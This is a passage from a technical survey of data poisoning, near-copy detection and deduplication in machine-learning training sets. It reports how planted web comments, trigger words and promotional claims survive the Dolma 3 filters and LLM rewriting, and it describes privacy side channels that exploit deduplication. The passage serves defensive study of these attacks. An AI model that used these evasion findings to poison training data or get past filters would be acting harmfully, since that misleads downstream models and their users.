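| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 52.7 | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 41.8 | 0.34 |
| 25 tokens replaced at random | 32.8 | 0.29 |

Copies of a passage with 15 tokens replaced at random, though badly distorted, increased memorization more than any of the paraphrases did. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original had a larger effect. In another test, replacing ten tokens with ones that fit the context, rather than with random ones, raised ρ only from 0.54 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared tokens and only slightly on meaning.

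The table suggests that meaning may matter somewhat more than that. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared fewer four-token sequences with the originals than the copies with 25 random replacements did, but their ρ was higher. However, the amount of shared wording varied widely, so some paraphrases may have kept long stretches of the original unchanged, which would produce the same pattern.

The test also favoured exact wording, because it measured how well the model predicted the original passage token by token. A paraphrase trains the model to predict different tokens, so a model could learn every fact in a passage from paraphrases and still score low. The result is good evidence that paraphrases are a poor way to make a model memorize exact text, but it doesn't show that the model learned little from them.

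Token matching would miss nearly all the paraphrases. If a GPT-4o paraphrase is about as long as its original, 29 shared sequences out of 97 give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.18, far below the thresholds of 0.7 to 0.8 that dataset owners commonly use.

Translations share even fewer tokens, and Shilov and colleagues did not test them. Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that translations affect more capable models more than the few shared tokens would explain.

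The two findings may be compatible, because the memorization tests used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. The smallest, with 125 million, was slightly more sensitive to altered copies than the larger ones, which could mean that smaller models rely more on surface patterns. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might depend more on meaning. They also suggest that stricter token matching could improve training efficiency more than semantic deduplication does. That may be true for small models but not large ones, and nobody has run the memorization test on a model close to the size of those now in use.

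### Planted claims in web comments

Someone who wants a model to repeat a claim doesn't need it to memorize any particular wording. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines claims that a contributor posts in the comment sections of other people's websites, and estimates how many of these comments would reach a language model's training data.

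They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of about 37 words, and ran the pages through the public tools behind a training dataset called Dolma 3. They estimated the share that passed each step:

| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of crawled pages |
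| The planted comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, blocked sites and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page is in English | 40.4% |
| A quality classifier accepts the page | 47.1% |
| Document-level deduplication | no effect on survival |
| All steps together | 0.13% of crawled pages |

Deduplication made no difference because it compared whole pages, and one shared comment adds little to the overlap between two pages. Comparing comments separately could find identical ones, and searching for long repeated passages might too, but Graf and colleagues did not test either method. Neither would reliably find the same claim in different words.

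The other filters removed most of the pages, but not because of the planted text. Pages passed the three filters 5.5% of the time with planted comments and 7.2% with their own comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters assess the whole page, and a short comment does little to change its language or quality.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% survival rate with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. The comparison assumes that the contributor can post on every page with a comment section. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only about 23% accepted comments without an account. Counting only those would reduce the rate to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. Moderators and spam filters would probably remove some of the remaining comments.

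The researchers also tested whether planted claims would change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The exchanges used in the test differed from those in the training data.

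The largest model favoured the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons when its training data contained no planted text. This rose to 63.7% when one training token in 100,000 came from the planted exchanges, and to 71.5% when one in 1,000 did. The model had learned something more general than the wording of the training examples, although the examples and the test statements followed similar patterns and shared many words.

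Most of the effect disappeared after further training on ordinary conversations, which developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. The same model then favoured the promoted company in about 54% of comparisons at either rate, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the planted text. Scores for the clean models varied by several points across sizes, so a gap this small could be noise. The study is stronger evidence that planted text can reach a dataset than that it would noticeably bias a finished assistant.

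### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This could also defend against planted text, because rewriting breaks up the exact wording that the text might rely on. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages with planted comments that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained, using another language model to judge cases where a simple text search wasn't enough.

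| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| The content of a harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A meaningless trigger word placed before such an answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger word | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly everything that depended on an exact string but kept about two-thirds of the claims. A good paraphrase should do this, since the rewriting model was instructed to preserve the meaning and had no information about which statements were planted. Rewriting could even make copies harder to detect. If 100 pages carry the same comment and a model rewrites each page separately, the dataset may contain many different wordings of the same claim, which token matching would no longer connect.

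The 65.3% is the share of claims that survived. We don't know how strongly the rewritten claims would affect a model, because Graf and colleagues did not train models on them. Only about half of the surviving claims kept their question-and-answer form. Losing that form could matter, because after further training, the largest models showed little or no effect from exchanges without explicit question-and-answer labels.

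In these tests, a reader could still find the claim in the rewritten page. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a dataset with no visible reference to its target could still influence a model after another model had paraphrased every sample. Deduplication can't catch this influence by finding a copied passage, because the dataset doesn't contain one.

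## Combining checks, and what they cost

A perceptual hash can match a re-saved photograph to the original, but it can't match a picture of fruit to one of a lighthouse. A feature search might, but only with a suitable encoder. Running several checks in sequence therefore catches more than any one check can. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar combination against mislabelled poisons: fast filters to sort the data, scores to decide what a person should inspect first, and nearest-neighbour tests to confirm suspicions.

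### An order for the checks

For near-copies, the checks that need the least compute should run first. Exact hashing, token matching and perceptual hashing remove most ordinary repeats, which would otherwise turn up in the feature search and make the unusual pairs harder to find.

The next step is a feature search with the encoder that the future model will use. This is easy for a latent diffusion model with a public autoencoder. For a classifier or language model trained from scratch, the encoder doesn't exist yet, so the owner has to use an earlier model of the same kind, or train once, search with that model, and train again.

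A second encoder can find near-copies that the first one missed. Suppose each of two encoders catches half the near-copies. If their misses are unrelated, flagging pairs that either encoder matches catches 75% of the near-copies, and flagging only pairs that both match catches 25%. If they miss the same near-copies, both rules catch 50%. Flagging pairs that either encoder matches also includes the false matches of both.

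Requiring both encoders to agree could miss a crafted pair, which may be close only under the encoder its maker targeted. An owner could instead use the second encoder to sort the pairs. A pair that is close under both encoders is more likely to be an ordinary copy or two pictures of one subject. A pair that is close under only one calls for a confirming test, such as decoding the suspect's latent to see whether the original appears. Nobody has measured how well this sequence works on near-copies.

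### Close in features, far apart in pixels

Ye and colleagues designed their near-copies to have a small feature distance and a large pixel distance. An owner can look for the same combination. The feature search has already narrowed the dataset to a list of close pairs, so measuring their pixel distances adds little work.

Many innocent pairs show this combination too:

| Innocent pair | Why the features are close | How to recognise it |
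|---|---|---|
| A photograph and a cropped or rotated copy | the encoder learned to ignore framing | a copy-detection encoder usually matches them |
| Two visitors' photographs of one landmark | the subject is the same | both show the same building |
| Two dogs of one breed in different parks | the encoder groups pictures by subject | the same caption fits both |
| Two tables with the same layout | the encoder loses the small print | the extracted text differs |
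| A document and its translation | the encoder represents meaning | translating one gives roughly the other |

A person can find out what the two items in each of these pairs have in common, but would find nothing in common between the fruit and the lighthouse. An owner looking for near-copies should treat the lack of a visible explanation as a reason to investigate a pair, not to clear it.

The signal's usefulness depends on the encoder. An autoencoder's latent follows the layout of the image, so benign pairs with close latents should usually look alike, and a pair that doesn't will stand out. CLIP produces many more benign pairs that are close in features but look different. The last layer of a fully trained classifier is worse still, because its features for each class tend to gather around a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. Any two images of lorries could therefore be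 close in features but far apart in pixels.

### A vote among neighbours

In a labelled dataset, an owner can also check whether an item's label fits its position in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this idea against feature collision, in which a crafted picture of a dog lies among the fish. Their method has four steps:

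1. Run every training picture through a pretrained network and record its features just before the final layer.
2. For each picture, find the k others whose features are closest.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
4. Drop the picture if its own label is different.

Suppose k is 5, and the crafted dog's neighbours are four fish and another crafted dog. The vote is four to one for "fish", so the program drops the picture. The crafted pictures can't form a majority in any neighbourhood if k is more than twice their number. The owner doesn't know that number, but can choose a large k.

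Peri and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. The second, convex polytope, surrounds the target with crafted pictures in feature space instead of placing them all at the target's position.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted pictures in each set | 50 | 5 |
| k | 5,000 | 50 |
| Crafted pictures removed, over all sets | 799 of 800 | 510 of 510 |
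| Clean pictures removed | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Every attack failed after this filtering. A simpler rule, which drops the pictures furthest from the centre of their class, caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision pictures. But even with the vote, most of the removed pictures were clean. In a feature-collision test, the filter removed about 300 clean pictures (0.6% of the 50,000 training pictures) along with 50 crafted ones. In the other test, it removed about 21 clean pictures along with 5 crafted ones.

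With a small k, the neighbourhood may contain mostly crafted pictures, while a very large k brings in enough pictures from other classes to outvote the labels of clean pictures. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. The defence worked less well when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many pictures as the others, but repeating that class's pictures before the vote restored the success rate.

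A later attack study, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), found that the vote caught every crafted picture once k reached about twice their number. The vote usually failed when the crafted pictures outnumbered those in the target's own class, and it was less effective when the target belonged to none of the classes. In one setting, stopping the attack completely meant discarding more than 70 pictures, 45 of them clean. The method is still a standard comparison, and *SAGE* (2026) calls it the most directly comparable of its baselines for attacks without a trigger.

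The vote detects labels that disagree with their neighbours, but a near-copy's label can agree with them. If a near-copy of a lighthouse photograph is labelled "lighthouse", its neighbours in feature space are lighthouses too, and the vote misses it. The 799 out of 800 result is therefore almost no evidence of the catch rate for near-copies like those in Ye and colleagues' experiment, where deduplication caught about half.

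Captions may give an owner another way to find disguised pictures. If the fruit picture's caption mentions fruit, it won't match the captions of its neighbours, and if it mentions a lighthouse, it won't match the picture itself. A person, or an encoder that the near-copy doesn't target, might detect that second mismatch. Checking captions wouldn't help when the disguised picture has the same subject as its original, such as a water bottle with and without a letter on it. None of these studies tried checking captions this way.

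### The near-clone regime

*Spectral* defences look for a shared direction. If many poisons push a model the same way, that direction may be among those in which the features vary most, or in which the model responds most strongly to a change in its input. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) shows that poisons can have a strong effect without creating such a direction.

The proof uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new item from its similarity to each training item. Here the similarity is

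k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two items can be and still count as similar. Suppose m poisons with the same wrong label, worth y, lie at practically one point, and a test item carrying the attacker's trigger lies at distance r from them. The poisons shift the prediction for that item by

Δf = y · exp(−r² / 2ℓ²) · m / (c + m)

where c grows with the size of the dataset and the strength of the regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting individual items too closely. The trace that a spectral defence might find is the square of the prediction's slope at the test item:

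Λ = (r² / ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

With nine poisons and y, c and ℓ all equal to 1, moving the test item closer gives:

| Distance r | Shift in the prediction | Spectral trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00008 |

The shift grows slightly while the trace falls about 2,000-fold. The poisons create a peak in the prediction, and the top of that peak is flat, so a test item there has almost no slope to detect. Granziol calls this the "near-clone regime".

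The result assumes kernel ridge regression, which is an exact model only of extremely wide networks. It also requires the poisons to form a tight cluster, carry wrong labels and dominate the prediction at the test item. The distance must be far smaller than the length scale, and the kernel must be nonlinear.

"Near-clone" refers to how close a test item is to a cluster of mislabelled poisons, whereas a near-copy is close to its original, can carry a correct label and need not belong to a cluster. The theorem therefore doesn't show that near-copies are undetectable. A feature search could also find a tight cluster of poisons by comparing items with one another, even if the cluster can't be detected from the model's slope.

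In a test on real networks, Granziol added a trigger to CIFAR-10 pictures, with 1% of the data poisoned. Without the trigger, pictures from the other nine classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's centre in feature space; with it, they lay 1.1 to 1.8 units away. The theory requires this kind of clustering, but the test doesn't establish that the distances are small enough. In separate tests, attacks began to succeed before the spectral trace became visible, as the theory suggests.

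The proposed defence penalises models whose loss changes sharply when the input changes. Granziol argues that the penalty increases the effective length scale ℓ and so makes the near-clone condition harder to meet. But for a fixed distance r, a larger ℓ makes r/ℓ smaller, so the condition should become easier to meet.

The penalty did weaken attacks in practice, but it also lowered accuracy. With 2% of the data poisoned, a stronger penalty cut attack success from 82.1% to 6.6% and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training the model with the stronger penalty for five times as long raised accuracy to 79.1%, but it also raised attack success to 70.7%.

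### Searching a billion items for 600 near-copies

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false matches when near-copies are very rare. Suppose a dataset has a billion items, 600 of which are near-copies, and a filter catches 90% of the near-copies but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other items. It flags 540 near-copies and about a million other items, so only about one flag in 1,850 is correct.

A false-match rate of 0.1% per item is already optimistic at this scale, because the filter has to compare each item with nearly a billion others. To achieve that rate, it could make only about one false match in a trillion comparisons. At the registries' target of one in ten million, a typical item would have about 100 false matches.

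If the owner deletes every flagged item, the million false flags remove 0.1% of the dataset, which is little compared with the half that some semantic deduplication removes. False flags matter more if the owner wants to review the flags, keep rare items or accuse someone of planting data. At ten seconds each, reviewing a million flags would take about 2,800 hours.

A second test can shrink the list. Suppose it confirms 90% of the 540 near-copies, leaving 486. How many of the final flags are correct then depends on its false-match rate:

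| Second test's false-match rate | Innocent items still flagged | Share of final flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 49% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 91% |

For half the final flags to be correct, the second test can wrongly confirm at most about one in 2,000 innocent items. For nine in ten to be correct, the limit is about one in 18,500. To be 95% confident that the true false-match rate is below one in 20,000, a tester would need to test about 60,000 innocent pairs and find no false matches.

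Those pairs also have to be ones that the first filter flagged. Random pairs would be too easy, because a second encoder might separate a lighthouse from a lorry but still make the same mistakes as the first on two similar lighthouses. A confirming test is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence.

The source of the items could provide that evidence. If one contributor supplied all 600 near-copies, the filter would flag 540 of them, compared with an average of 0.6 items for an honest contributor who supplied 600. A filter that caught only half would still flag 300. This works only if the owner knows where the items came from. An honest contributor can also have many false matches, for example by supplying hundreds of tables with the same layout.

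### Testing the trained model is a weak confirmation

The owner could also train the model and run a membership inference test to see whether it behaves as if it had been trained on the original. But a positive result might come from a similar item instead. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with news articles, many of which had ordinary near-duplicates on other sites.

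Language models were trained on some of the articles, and the test was set to wrongly identify about 1% of absent articles as present when the training data contained no near-duplicates. When an article was absent but a near-duplicate was in the training data, the test wrongly identified the article as present 99.7% of the time. If a tenth of absent articles had near-duplicates in the data, the test would wrongly identify about 11% of all absent articles as present.

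Liu and colleagues deduplicated the data with MinHash at a Jaccard threshold of 0.80, retrained the model and used a more lenient test with a nominal error rate of 5%. The test still wrongly identified absent articles as training data in 92% of cases where the remaining near-duplicates had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70, and in 99% of cases at 0.70 to 0.80. With paraphrases, the rate was only 10%, probably because the test mainly responds to shared wording.

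Image classifiers behaved somewhat differently. When the training set contained eight faithful altered versions of a picture, those versions largely took the picture's place, and the ability to tell whether the exact picture was present fell from 0.55 to 0.11 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

A positive result still suggests that the model saw something similar, which could prompt a search for a disguised copy. However, Liu and colleagues did not try the test on near-copies crafted to look different.

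### How removing one item can reveal another

Deduplication removes an item because a similar one is present, so whether one contributor's item is kept depends on what other people have supplied. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, show that this can leak information. Suppose someone wants to know whether a clinic's private training set contains a particular patient's photograph. They add an item that the filter will treat as a duplicate of the photograph, then test whether the trained model has learned that item. If it hasn't, the filter probably removed the item, which suggests that the photograph was in the training set.

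This is easier than testing for the photograph directly, because the person can plant an item that the model is likely to memorise if it survives. Some filters remove every copy, which makes the signal clear. Others keep one, so a single planted duplicate may survive by chance. The person can avoid this problem by planting several items that each resemble the photograph but don't resemble one another closely enough to count as duplicates. They all survive if the photograph is absent, but at most one survives if it is present.

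Debenedetti and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 for 250 target pictures. The table shows how many of the targets in the training data the best attack identified when it made false identifications only 0.01% of the time:

| Deduplication | Planted items per target | Targets identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6.3% |
| Exact or approximate, removing all copies | 1 | 98.0% |
| Exact, keeping one copy | 1 | 40.9% |
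| Approximate, keeping one copy | 8 | 90.4% |

An attack without planted items identified fewer than 3% of the targets, with or without deduplication. The extra leak therefore requires a contributor who can both add items and query the model.

Defences against poisoning can have the same weakness if they remove items because of their relationship to others. In federated learning, one such defence reduces the influence of participants whose updates are suspiciously similar. Debenedetti and colleagues used its behaviour to tell, with 85% accuracy, whether a particular participant was present, compared with 67.5% for a strong test that didn't exploit the defence. Adding more filters against near-copies may therefore create more of these leaks, and someone using near-copies as probes gets clearer results from a filter that reliably connects them with their originals.

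### What happens to a privacy guarantee

*Differential privacy* is meant to limit what anyone can learn about a single item in a dataset. It requires that changing one item makes no training outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each item's influence on training updates and adding random noise.

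The usual calculation of ε assumes that changing one item in the collected data changes only one item in the training data. Approximate deduplication can break this assumption. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates of one picture. After deduplication, the training data differed by 256 items depending on whether the collected data included that picture.

The standard calculation gave ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but the attack showed that the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. An outcome can become at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 1,800 times as likely at 7.5. The calculation was correct for the deduplicated dataset, but protecting the people whose data the owner collected requires a guarantee that covers the original dataset.

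Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated items are themselves a serious privacy risk and the protection from differential privacy weakens rapidly as copies accumulate. Randomly changing the similarity threshold wouldn't fix the leak, because most of the planted items survived small changes to the threshold. They say the privacy calculation has to include the deduplication step.

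Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, show how to do this by limiting the number of other items, p, that one item can affect. For a simple method that adds noise to a calculated statistic, the corrected guarantee is

ε_total = ε(1 + p)

Under their version of approximate deduplication, p is at most twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. If that group has five items, p can be as high as 10, which would raise a nominal ε of 0.1 to 1.1.

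Hu and colleagues expect p to be small in realistic datasets, and point out that near-duplicates usually make up less than a tenth of text datasets. But their limit depends on the size of the largest group of near-duplicates, not on their overall share of the data. One cluster in LAION-440M contained about 307,000 copies of a flag, which would make the guarantee meaningless. Exact deduplication that keeps one copy should weaken the guarantee much less, because adding an item can displace at most one other.

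Hu and colleagues also describe a worst case in which every item is close to a missing one but not to any of the others. Adding the missing item would cause deduplication to remove all the rest. They consider such datasets to be of little practical interest, but Debenedetti and colleagues created a similar arrangement by planting items, so an owner who accepts data from strangers can't rule it out.

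Hu and colleagues suggest handling bad cases with *propose-test-release*. The owner proposes a limit on how much one item can matter, tests whether the dataset safely meets it, and declines to train if it doesn't. The test also needs random noise, because a refusal could otherwise reveal something about the data. Hu and colleagues work out the details for a different preprocessing step and say the approach extends to deduplication. A single contributor could still cause a refusal by planting items arranged to make the dataset fail the test.

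Another remedy is to add noise to the filter's decisions, but private filters are harder to build correctly and can need more data or computation than private training. An owner can also base preprocessing on public data alone. For deduplication, this could mean comparing each item only with a fixed public collection, so that no contributor's data affects whether anyone else's is kept. Such a filter could catch near-copies of published photographs but would miss copies of other contributors' private ones.
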